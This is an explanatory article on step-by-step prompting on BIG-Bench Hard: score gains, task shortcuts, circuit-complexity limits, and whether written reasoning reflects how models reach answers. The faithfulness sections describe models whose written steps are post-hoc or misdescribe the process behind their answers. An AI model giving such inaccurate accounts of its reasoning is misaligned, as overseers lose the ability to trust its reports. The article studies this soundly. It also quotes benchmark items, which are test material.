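# Step-by-step prompting on BIG-Bench Hard and whether the written steps reflect genuine reasoning

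## The task suite, the prompting method and the question

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of 23 tasks for testing language models. The tasks range from evaluating a short logical formula to spotting which of two sentences is sarcastic. Suzgun and colleagues assembled the set in 2022 from problems on which the models of the time did worse than the average human rater. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) describes step-by-step prompting as especially effective on these tasks.

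Researchers have disputed since at least 2023 whether a correct derivation followed by a correct answer shows how the model reached that answer. Readers naturally assume it does, because the written steps look like reasoning. A good deal of the evidence in this dispute comes from BBH.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example "Mary had a little", which is very likely to be followed by "lamb". Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software around the network adds that token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the answer is complete.

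A network has a fixed number of layers, so each forward pass can do only a limited amount of work, as *State over Tokens* (2025) points out. If a problem needs more successive operations than the layers can perform, a model that must answer at once has to guess or find a shortcut. A model that first writes down an intermediate result can read it in every later pass. *State over Tokens* therefore treats the written tokens as the state of a longer computation, like the carried digits in a sum done on paper. The tokens also read as English, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that later passes use them in a way that matches their English meaning.

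### Prompting with and without steps

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. It often includes worked examples, which are solved questions placed before the new one to show the model how to respond without retraining. In answer-only prompting, each worked example contains only a question and its answer, and the model responds with only an answer.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a short derivation between the question and answer in the worked examples. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The answer-only version gives 11, while the new version first states that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. They then asked the model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the answer-only example, the model answered 27.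 After the example with a derivation, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The team, all at Google, called such a series of intermediate steps a chain of thought.

Ling and colleagues had already used written steps, in the form of natural-language rationales, for mathematical word problems in 2017, and Nye and colleagues had a model predict a program's output by first predicting its intermediate results line by line. Wei and colleagues then showed that a large off-the-shelf model would write useful steps after seeing as few as eight handwritten examples. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and their scores did not improve. Users later found that a plain instruction to think step by step could replace the examples, and developers now train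 reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before they answer.

The 2022 experiments also included two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra forward passes but no content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than answer-only prompting on GSM8K. The gain there therefore depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer, and cannot be explained by extra computing time alone or by steps that merely call up relevant knowledge.

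### What BBH contains

BBH is a subset of BIG-Bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), a collection of 204 tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, counts 450 contributing authors from 132 institutions. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models already outscored the average human rater on 65% of the BIG-Bench tasks, so the full collection was becoming less useful for showing where models fail.

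Schaeffer and colleagues list the rules Suzgun's team used to select tasks from BIG-Bench. The team dropped every task with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human-rater baseline, or a scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match. It then dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks. "Hard" therefore means hard for models of 2022, which could not do these tasks as well as people when asked for the answer directly.

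The 23 tasks contain 6,511 questions in total. According to Kearns, at most 250 were sampled per task, but the total exceeds 5,750 (23 times 250) because two tasks come in three versions with 250 questions each. Logical Deduction (put objects in order from a few clues) and Tracking Shuffled Objects (follow a series of swaps) both have versions with three, five and seven objects. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) therefore lists 27 tasks in the stored dataset. Of the 27 files, 24 hold 250 questions each, and the other three hold 187 (Causal Judgement), 178 (Snarks) and 146 (Penguins in a Table).

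*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) divides the suite into 11 algorithmic tasks and 12 natural-language tasks. Algorithmic tasks are those a fixed procedure can solve without knowledge of the world. They include the two tasks with three versions, as well as Word Sorting, Object Counting, Multi-Step Arithmetic, Dyck Languages (closing a series of open brackets in the right order) and Web of Lies (working out who is telling the truth). The simplest is Boolean Expressions, which involves finding the value of a formula built from True, False, "and", "or", "not" and brackets. A typical question is `not ( ( not not True ) )`, whose answer is False.

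The natural-language tasks require some knowledge of the world or of how people talk. Snarks, the sarcasm task, asks which of two nearly identical sentences is sarcastic. In one example, the first sentence is "Yes, because having interests and actively researching them is a huge waste", and the second ends in "a huge deal" instead. The first is sarcastic, but no short procedure can determine that. The division between the groups is imprecise, though, because Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument is deductively valid, is in the natural-language group even though validity depends only on an argument's form.

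A right answer on BBH is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another five have at most five, so guessing earns a fair score. Some questions also have shortcuts. In Geometric Shapes, the model has to name the figure that a piece of drawing code would produce, and the answer is a triangle whenever the code contains exactly three line commands (written "L"). A model could learn to count the letter L without working out the shape. The questions are also short, averaging about 700 characters across the tasks, and most need only a few steps. Because the best models had passed 90% by 2025, Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which replaces each task with a harder one of the same kind.

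The simplicity of the algorithmic tasks makes the written steps easier to study. Unlike with a joke, anyone can compute the correct value at every intermediate point and compare it with what the model wrote there.

### Four questions within "genuine reasoning"

Wei and colleagues explicitly left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning. That question includes at least four separate ones, and an experiment can answer one of them without answering the others.

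**Do the steps cause the answer?** A model writes its steps before its answer, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this order does not make the steps the cause. The network may in effect have determined the answer while processing the question, then produced steps that lead to it, which is called post-hoc reasoning. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with "CoT-as-computation", in which the steps contribute to computing the answer. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to cut the steps short, alter them or replace them, and see whether the answer changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, offer a simple criterion: a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its logical negation leaves the answer the same.

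**Are the steps logically valid?** This is the easiest question to check because it concerns only the text. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA, a Google model, reached correct answers on GSM8K. The logic and mathematics were right throughout in 48 of them, and the other two reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with minor errors such as a calculation slip or one missing step. These are good results for the written steps, but they don't show how the model used them.

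The question is whether the written steps describe the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Readers therefore can't measure faithfulness by judging how good the steps look, because they don't already know how the model reached its answer. An answer key can't measure it either, because a faithful account of a bad inference has to include the bad inference.

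Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Every explanation simplifies the model's actual process, so a determined critic will always find some input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful the steps are, and for which tasks and inputs.

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down further. They require that the steps matter to the answer, that the answer depends on them, that the steps include every critical cause of the answer, and that the reasoning in them is sound. The last requirement fits awkwardly with the others. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately, yet they list it among conditions that are jointly necessary. Treating validity as a separate question avoids the problem.

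**Does the skill carry over to unfamiliar versions of the task?** Someone who understands a procedure can apply it to a longer problem or to one in new notation. In an early test of this, Wei and colleagues gave models worked examples of joining the last letters of two-word names, then tested them on names of three and four words. Answer-only prompting failed on the longer names. With chains of thought, scores rose with model size but stayed below those for two-word names. A model that identifies shapes by counting the letter L, the line command, would do well on Geometric Shapes but would fail a similar test where three line commands could draw something other than a triangle.

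An invented example shows how one of the four can hold without the others. The formula `True and not ( False or True )` has the value False. Suppose a model writes that "False or True" is True, that "not True" is False, that "True and False" is False, and that the answer is therefore False. Every step is valid. An experimenter then replaces these steps with a version that begins with the mistake "False or True is False" and reasons correctly from there to True. If the model still answers False, it had another way to get the answer and did not need the steps. Perhaps it had learned in training that formulas beginning with "True and not" are usually False. In that case the steps also misdescribe how the model got its answer, and it will probably make mistakes on formulas that begin differently.

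A second model writes that "False or True" is False, that "not False" is False, and that "True and False" is False. It gives the same correct answer because the errors in its first two steps cancel out. When the experimenter corrects the second step to "not False is True", the model changes its answer to True. Its logic is invalid, but its answer depends on the steps. If the network did compute those wrong values, the steps are also a faithful record of its computation.

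Lanham and colleagues stress that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning are different things. A network could carry out a series of operations internally and then write them down, so the steps would be post-hoc but still accurate. Steps that do cause the answer can also mislead, for instance by leaving out a cue in the prompt that shaped them.

Those who read the steps as reasoning begin by noting that models answer more questions correctly when they write them. Wei and colleagues also see the chain as an interpretable window that suggests how the model may have reached its answer and where it went wrong. Others, including Barez and colleagues, argue that the text often diverges from the computation behind the answer and should not count as an explanation without separate verification. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought base a central claim on the steps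 being an accurate account. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that steps that fail to mention an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and can still carry that influence through to the answer. They therefore object to one common way of judging chains unfaithful, though they do not claim that all chains are faithful.

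## How much written steps raised scores on the suite

### The 2022 experiment

Suzgun and colleagues wanted to know whether models failed the BBH tasks because they lacked the ability or because answer-only prompts failed to reveal it. They tried answer-only and step-by-step prompts on three models. One was PaLM 540B, Google's largest language model at the time, with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The other two were OpenAI models, InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions, and Codex, which was trained on large amounts of computer code.

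Each prompt with steps opened with three handwritten worked examples of the task. Schaeffer and colleagues print one for Boolean Expressions that evaluates `not ( ( not not True ) )`. It first gives the order of operations, which is brackets, then "not", "and" and "or". It then labels the inner part A, works out that A = not not True = not False = True, substitutes that value to get "not True", and answers False.

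The team scored answers by exact match, giving credit only for answers identical to those in the key. This is harsh on Word Sorting, where one misplaced word makes the whole list wrong. The team also didn't score the written steps, so a model that reasons badly but reaches the right answer gets full marks.

When prompted to write out steps, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17, according to the AI news site Synced in *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance*. The steps raised all three models' scores by double digits.

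The passes on 17 of 23 tasks may not all be due to the written steps. Suzgun's team kept only tasks on which the best model in previously published results fell short of the raters, but a newer model such as Codex could have passed some of them with answer-only prompts. The rise within each model is cleaner evidence, since only the prompt changed.

### Which tasks and models gained

Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the 2022 data and found that Codex had gained more from the steps than either of the other models, which the original paper had not pointed out. Its high average came from large improvements on the algorithmic tasks. On the natural-language tasks it improved only a little, and on some it got worse. They also ran Codex themselves with both kinds of prompt and closely matched the published scores on every task except Word Sorting.

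Schaeffer and colleagues connect Codex's lead with separate work suggesting that models reason better after heavy training on code. That may be right, but the three models differed in many ways besides their training data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether training on code explains the lead.

The division between the two groups of tasks makes sense given what each step requires of the model. Cohen and Cohen note that on the language tasks, the individual steps within a general strategy still require some kind of AI. A model can start a Snarks question by writing "let's compare the two sentences", but it still has to judge which sentence is sarcastic, which is about as hard as the original question. By contrast, each written step in a Boolean expression task leaves a smaller expression to evaluate.

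Later models show the same overall benefit. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on BBH without worked examples, comparing a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking with one that asked for the answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under each prompt and the difference in percentage points.

| Model | Answer only | With steps | Difference |
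|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 49.7 | 77.7 | +28.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.9 | 83.6 | +26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.8 | 78.9 | +24.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.3 | 71.6 | +21.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 84.6 | +20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 62.8 | +17.2 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 59.0 | 75.1 | +16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.4 | 71.3 | +15.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 47.3 | 62.4 | +15.1 |
| Phi-3 Small | 55.1 | 70.0 | +14.9 |
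| Gemma 2 9B | 50.8 | 58.7 | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47.6 | 52.6 | +5.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 39.3 | +4.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.9 | 29.8 | −2.1 |

Written steps raised scores by about 15 points on average. The four smallest gains all came from models with seven to nine billion parameters, which fits Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that small models write fluent steps without benefiting from them. Moving from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 70B added 9 points to the answer-only score and 16 to the score with steps.

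These averages also limit how many questions could have needed the steps. GPT-4o answered 64.5% of the questions correctly without steps and 84.6% with them. The two figures add up to 149.1%, so it must have answered at least 49.1% correctly both ways. It could answer those questions without writing anything first, though sometimes by luck. It may still have relied on the steps when it wrote them, but the scores don't show whether it did. On at least another 20.1% of the questions, it was right only when it wrote the steps.

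### Mathematics, logic and the equals sign

Sprague and colleagues ran these tests as part of a broader study of where chain of thought helps. They started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, and selected 110 that compared prompts with and without steps. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons. Steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across all other categories, the average was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. They don't count the 0.7-point difference as a success, because writing steps takes more computation and a fair test would give the answer-only prompt the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

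BBH showed the largest gain of any dataset outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic. This still fits the pattern of larger gains in those three areas, because Sprague and colleagues classed BBH as a mixed dataset and many of its tasks are algorithmic. Some are also more mathematical than their names suggest. Navigate, for example, asks whether a series of turns and steps leads back to the starting point, which can be worked out by counting.

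Their own experiments on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4% with steps. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 86.5% with steps and 87.3% without. Across the 13 datasets on commonsense, knowledge and less formal reasoning, 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairings showed a statistically significant gain, 26 of them on MMLU or its harder version, MMLU Pro.

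MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from history to physics. To test whether written steps help with knowledge in general, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with the sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from steps, and accuracy on the rest was almost the same with and without them.

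The equals sign is a rough marker of calculation. Because it can appear in the response, a question's group depends partly on what the model writes, so the questions can't be sorted until the model has answered. Including the response does catch questions that involve arithmetic without showing any in their wording. Sprague and colleagues looked for another feature that would predict a benefit on the non-mathematical questions and found none.

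They then asked whether the steps help with making a plan, such as turning a word problem into equations, or with carrying it out. They had models write the plan as a short Python program for mathematics problems and as a set of formal statements for logic problems. The model then either gave the answer straight from its plan or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter carried out the mathematics plans and a theorem prover carried out the logic plans.

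Models generally needed written steps to carry out a plan accurately, and having the plan alone did not account for most of the gain. In most settings, the software carried out the plan better than models that wrote out steps. This suggests that the steps mainly help the model keep track of intermediate values. A Boolean expression is an extreme case because the formula in the question is already the plan, and the model only has to carry it out.

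This is evidence that the steps contribute to the answer on algorithmic tasks, but it gives little reason to think they do on tasks like Snarks. The benefit also doesn't show that models follow the logic of the derivations, because Schaeffer and colleagues got nearly the same average improvement on BBH from worked examples whose logic they had deliberately broken.

### What a BBH score can hide

Tasks differ in how much a model can score by guessing, which complicates comparisons between them. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns lists how many answer options 19 of the tasks had on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Boolean Expressions had two, Geometric Shapes had 11 and Object Counting had 19. Random guessing would score about 30% on average across the 19 tasks. Llama 2 7B's scores of 29.8% and 31.9% in Sprague and colleagues'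 tests are therefore close to chance, and the two-point loss means very little.

A simple correction helps. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability *c* of guessing right. Its expected score *s* is then

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which gives *k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports PaLM 540B's scores on the BIG-Bench versions of several of these tasks, with five examples in the prompt and no written steps. PaLM scored 55.3% on Navigate and 54.2% on Hyperbaton, which asks which of two sentences puts its adjectives in the usual English order. Both tasks have two options, so *c* is 0.5 and the corrected scores are only about 11% and 8%.

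The correction matters for gains as well as scores. A model that starts at chance can gain at most 50 points on a two-option task, but about 95 on Object Counting. Several of the language tasks, including Snarks, Causal Judgement and Formal Fallacies, have only two options, which could explain part of their smaller gains. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because Boolean Expressions and Web of Lies also have two options, and written steps didn't improve GPT-4o's score on CommonsenseQA, which has five.

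Individual tasks are also small. Random guessing on the 250 Boolean Expressions questions would score between about 44% and 56% nineteen times out of twenty, so a gap of a few points on a single task is weak evidence of a real difference.

Shortcuts can make written steps look either less or more useful than they are for reasoning about shapes. Tay and colleagues give a typical Geometric Shapes question, the drawing code `M 31,29 L 34,76 L 82,16 L 31,29`. M places the pen and each L draws a line, with the last one returning to the start, so the shape is a triangle. The letter-counting shortcut that Kazemi and colleagues describe gives the same answer. If a model can count the letters within a single forward pass, the shortcut raises its answer-only score and makes the steps look less useful than they would be for someone tracing the shape. If the model needs to write out the commands to count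 them, the steps will raise its score even though the model does no geometry.

BBH's questions are short and need few steps, so the suite is also a poor guide to whether written steps would stay accurate over a long argument.

Changes in training can also affect scores as much as written steps do. Tay and colleagues briefly continued training PaLM on exercises that included filling in missing stretches of text. This used about 0.1% more computation and no new data, but PaLM's score on Snarks without written steps rose from 69.1% to 86.1%. Kearns ran a standard statistical analysis on the BBH scores of 4,395 models on the leaderboard and found one dominant factor, which appeared to reflect model size more than any particular ability. A high BBH score may therefore reflect a model's size more than how it reasons.

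Faulty questions seem to be a smaller problem, at least in the tasks that researchers have audited. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took 200 questions each from Object Counting, Logical Deduction and Navigate. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They judged nine Object Counting questions too badly written to keep, and these had caused about a quarter of the models' apparent errors on that task. They found no bad questions in the other two tasks. The method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key, so nine is a minimum.

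Vendrow and colleagues say the error rate is low because a program generated the questions. The same explanation should apply to Boolean Expressions, whose answers a computer can work out exactly, but not to Snarks or Causal Judgement, where the answer key records human judgement.

### Scores above 90%

Kazemi and colleagues observed in February 2025 that BBH began to disappear from reports on new models once the best scores passed 90%. That winter, Vendrow and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting, and it made no errors on the three audited tasks once they removed the bad questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which used BBH as one of its six tests, stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. Its maintainers said the tests had become obsolete as models improved at reasoning and at acting as agents.

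High scores leave little room to measure a gain from written steps. Vendrow and colleagues also left the instruction to think step by step out of their prompts for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, because those models were already trained to do so. Omitting the instruction therefore no longer produces an answer-only condition, so the 2022 comparison between answer-only and step-by-step prompts doesn't work for these reasoning models.

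Researchers still use BBH, often to test smaller models. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a prompt into a model's weights, uses it with an instruction to think step by step but without the original worked examples. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use it to study whether written steps constrain the answer. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 57.9% on 5,511 of the questions, within a point of the 58.7% that Sprague and colleagues measured two years earlier.

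## Evaluating a Boolean expression with and without steps

"Not" swaps True and False. "And" gives True only if both sides are True, and "or" gives True if at least one side is. Brackets come first, then "not", then "and", then "or".

The suite's example, `not ( ( not not True ) )`, uses only "not". Each "not" flips the value, so the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. Here there are three, so the answer is False. A model could count them and answer correctly without evaluating the expression in order.

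A longer expression needs all three operators:

| Operation | What remains |
|---|---|
| Start | `not ( True and False ) or ( False or True ) and not True` |
| Brackets | `not False or True and not True` |
| Not | `True or True and False` |
| And | `True or False` |
| Or | `True` |

The order of operations matters in the middle row. Someone who evaluated `True or True and False` from left to right would reduce `True or True` to True, then evaluate `True and False` and answer False.

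### Right answers without a full evaluation

The "or" in the longer expression is at the top level, outside all the brackets, so it runs last. The part before it, `not ( True and False )`, is True, so the whole expression is True whatever comes after the "or", however long it is. If an expression has no "or" at the top level, a False joined to the rest by "and" makes the whole expression False.

A model could therefore wrongly write that `( False or True ) and not True` is True and still give the right final answer.

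The share of constants that can be skipped grows as expressions get longer. An expression might have eight constants, joined in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, then into one whole, with every constant and every operator ("and" or "or") chosen by a coin toss. The left side of each join settles the value half the time, so someone who works from left to right and skips whatever no longer matters will read an average of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, of the eight constants. With 32 constants, the average is 7.6. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model evaluated the whole expression.

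### Circuits and depth

Some expressions allow no such shortcuts, so their operations must be done one after another. A network's fixed number of layers then becomes a limit. Complexity theory, the study of the time, memory and other resources that problems require, uses circuits to make this limit precise.

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one value from its inputs, such as the "and" of two values. A circuit's size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes when as much as possible happens in parallel.

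The expression with eight constants joined in pairs takes three rounds, and one with 1,024 constants takes ten. Doubling the length adds only one round. Lopsided expressions seem to need many more rounds, because in `( ( ( True and False ) or True ) and False )` each bracket has to wait for the one inside it. An evaluator can shorten the wait by working out the outer part for both possible values of the inner part while the inner part is still being computed. If it does this for enough parts of the expression, the number of rounds again grows only with the logarithm of the length.

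Two classes of problem are relevant here, and in both, the circuit's size may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, using gates that read at most two inputs.
- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input. Their gates can read any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1.

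Majority gates let a circuit count, so deciding whether the number of "nots" in a row is odd or even is a TC⁰ problem. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas is NC¹-complete. This means that NC¹ circuits can evaluate them, and that a very simple translation turns any NC¹ problem into a formula to evaluate. If fixed-depth circuits could evaluate every formula, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

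A forward pass of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, resembles a fixed-depth circuit. In every layer, each position in the text performs the same few sums, products and divisions on numbers from other positions. A longer input makes this circuit wider but not deeper, as He, Fan and colleagues explain in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026). William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that the pass stays within TC⁰ if the network's numbers are limited to a precision, in bits, proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For 4,096 tokens, that logarithm is 12. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without written steps place them inside TC⁰.

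Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture*, extended the result to transformers with rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding each token's position. They also showed directly that, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, no such transformer with a fixed number of layers and a width at most proportional to the input length can evaluate every Boolean formula in one pass.

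### From Boolean formulas to arithmetic and back to steps

The best-known version of this argument concerns arithmetic. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied expressions built from numbers, brackets and the four basic operations. To avoid fractions and rounding, they calculated modulo a prime *p*, so every value is a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1.

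Boolean formulas are a special case of such expressions. Write 1 for True and 0 for False, and translate the operators as follows:

| Boolean | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| not *x* | 1 − *x* |
| *x* and *y* | *x* × *y* |
| *x* or *y* | 1 − (1 − *x*) × (1 − *y*) |

In the longer expression above, `not ( True and False )` becomes 1 − 1 × 0 = 1. The part after the top-level "or" becomes (1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 1)) × (1 − 1) = 1 × 0 = 0. Joining the two with "or" gives 1 − (1 − 1) × (1 − 0) = 1, which is True.

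The table's formula for "or" uses each side once. The alternative, *x* + *y* − *x* × *y*, uses each side twice, so an expression with many nested "ors" would grow exponentially. The translation is also easy to carry out, since the only difficulty is matching the brackets, which takes only counting, and a TC⁰ circuit can count.

Suppose that a transformer with a fixed number of layers could evaluate every arithmetic expression without writing intermediate steps. Someone could then evaluate any Boolean formula by translating it into arithmetic and giving the result to the transformer. The translation and the transformer are both fixed-depth circuits, so together they would form a fixed-depth circuit that evaluates every Boolean formula. By Buss's theorem, TC⁰ would then equal NC¹.

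Feng and colleagues therefore assume that the classes differ. Under that assumption, they prove that for any number of layers and any polynomial limit on how the network's width grows with the input, there is a length at which no such transformer can directly answer every arithmetic expression correctly. They prove the same for systems of linear equations.

Written steps remove the obstacle because each pass through the model only has to produce the next token, which takes little computation. In their format, each step carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression unchanged. They prove that a transformer with five layers, and a width that doesn't depend on the length of the expression, can write the whole derivation correctly. To prove this, they construct the network by hand. Its attention heads, which move information between positions, either copy a value from the one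 earlier position that meets some condition or average over several positions. The remaining parts multiply, choose between cases and look up results in a table.

Writing out the derivation lets the model do far more computation than it can in one pass, because every written token goes back in as input. Feng and colleagues describe this as an increase in "effective depth", which grows with the number of tokens written.

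If a model copies out the remaining expression after every operation, the total length of its steps grows roughly with the square of the expression's length. In principle, it could use far fewer tokens. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, use an earlier theorem that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised step-by-step computer program, with a number of tokens proportional to the program's running time. A program can evaluate a Boolean formula in one read-through if it keeps a stack of unfinished brackets, so the number of tokens need only be proportional to the formula's length. *LED* (2026), a paper on another kind of language model, notes that a transformer is still confined to TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

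Le and colleagues also prove that increasing the number of steps allowed on an input of length *n* from *r*(*n*) to *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) makes strictly more problems solvable, for any ε above zero, provided *r*(*n*) is at least *n*. The proof needs no unproved assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹. The result isn't specifically about Boolean formulas, however, since a number of steps proportional to the input length is already enough to evaluate them.

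### Whether the assumption has been settled

The case against direct answers depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which Chen and colleagues called an open question in 2024. Its status needs rechecking because AI systems have since solved many old problems in complexity theory. In late November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was describing new solutions week by week. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) lists results that include a proof that two algebraic complexity classes, VP and VNP, differ, and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, but it does not list a resolution of TC⁰ versus NC¹.

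Other papers from the autumn give indirect evidence that whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ was still an open question. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026), from September, says it is unknown whether certain circuits weaker than TC⁰ can solve everything in EXP, a vast class that contains NC¹. A proof that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve all NC¹ problems would have shown that these weaker circuits cannot solve everything in EXP. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026), from 10 November, says nobody knows whether NC¹ differs from the counting hierarchy, a class thought to be far larger. Complexity theorists have known since the 1990s that uniform TC⁰, where one simple rule generates the circuits for all lengths, is smaller than the counting hierarchy, so a proof that it equals NC¹ would have shown that NC¹ is smaller too.

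The problem therefore still appears to be open in early December 2026, though at the present pace it may be settled soon. If the classes turned out to be equal, some family of fixed-depth circuits could evaluate every formula, and this argument that steps are necessary would fail. The five-layer construction would still hold, because it doesn't assume the classes differ.

### Short expressions and typical expressions

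Even if the classes differ, the theorem has little relevance to BBH. It concerns what happens as expressions grow without limit, while the suite's example has one constant and three operators. There are only finitely many expressions up to any fixed length, so a large enough network could in principle store all the answers.

Experiments by He and colleagues show roughly where the limit lies. They trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a sequence of moves, drawn from a set of 60 that can be pictured as the rotations of an icosahedron. This problem is NC¹-complete, like formula evaluation. The models that had to answer without written steps still received the correct running result at every position during training, so lack of feedback can't explain their failures. With two layers, a model could follow about 8 moves, with four about 30, and with eight about 110. Models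 trained to write the running result after every move were right at every length tested, up to 128.

These numbers don't transfer directly to Boolean expressions, but if eight layers can follow 110 dependent moves, a model with dozens of layers has enough depth to evaluate a short one in a single pass, provided it learned how in training.

Training may not have taught a model to do everything in one pass that its depth allows. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same problem in words, with a table of what each rotation does. Without written steps, no model scored above 3%, even on sequences of four moves, where guessing gives 1.7%. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% at four moves and 29% at eight. He and colleagues read these results as the return to the baseline that their theory predicts. But the theory concerns long sequences,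 and a deep network could easily do four table look-ups. The models also did equally badly on two easier sets of moves, for which fixed-depth circuits suffice at any length, so something other than the depth limit must have stopped them. Perhaps their training hadn't prepared them to use such a table without writing out steps. A gain from written steps on a short task therefore doesn't show that the task was too deep for one pass.

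The theorem also concerns the worst case. It guarantees that at some length a transformer will get at least one expression wrong, but the transformer could still get nearly all of them right. He and colleagues distinguish problems of this kind from "average-case serial" problems, where every fixed-depth method fails on a sizeable share of typical inputs. The distinction matters for Boolean expressions because a random expression often has a part that determines its value, so a test made of random expressions can be much easier than the hardest expressions of the same length.

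### What a model learns to do

Feng and colleagues proved that suitable network weights exist. To test whether training finds them, they also trained small transformers from scratch on a million examples per dataset. On arithmetic with four to six operators, three-layer models were almost perfect if the training examples contained the steps. Models trained only on questions and answers did much worse, even with five layers. These expressions are again too short to test the theorem, but the results show that steps make the task easier to learn.

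The models with steps also tolerated errors in their training data. When 30% of the training examples lacked a step and had one wrong token, a three-layer model was still right more than 95% of the time. Another model, trained on expressions with up to 15 operators, also did well on expressions with 16, 17 and 18 operators. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned the procedure, at least to some extent, rather than memorised the training data.

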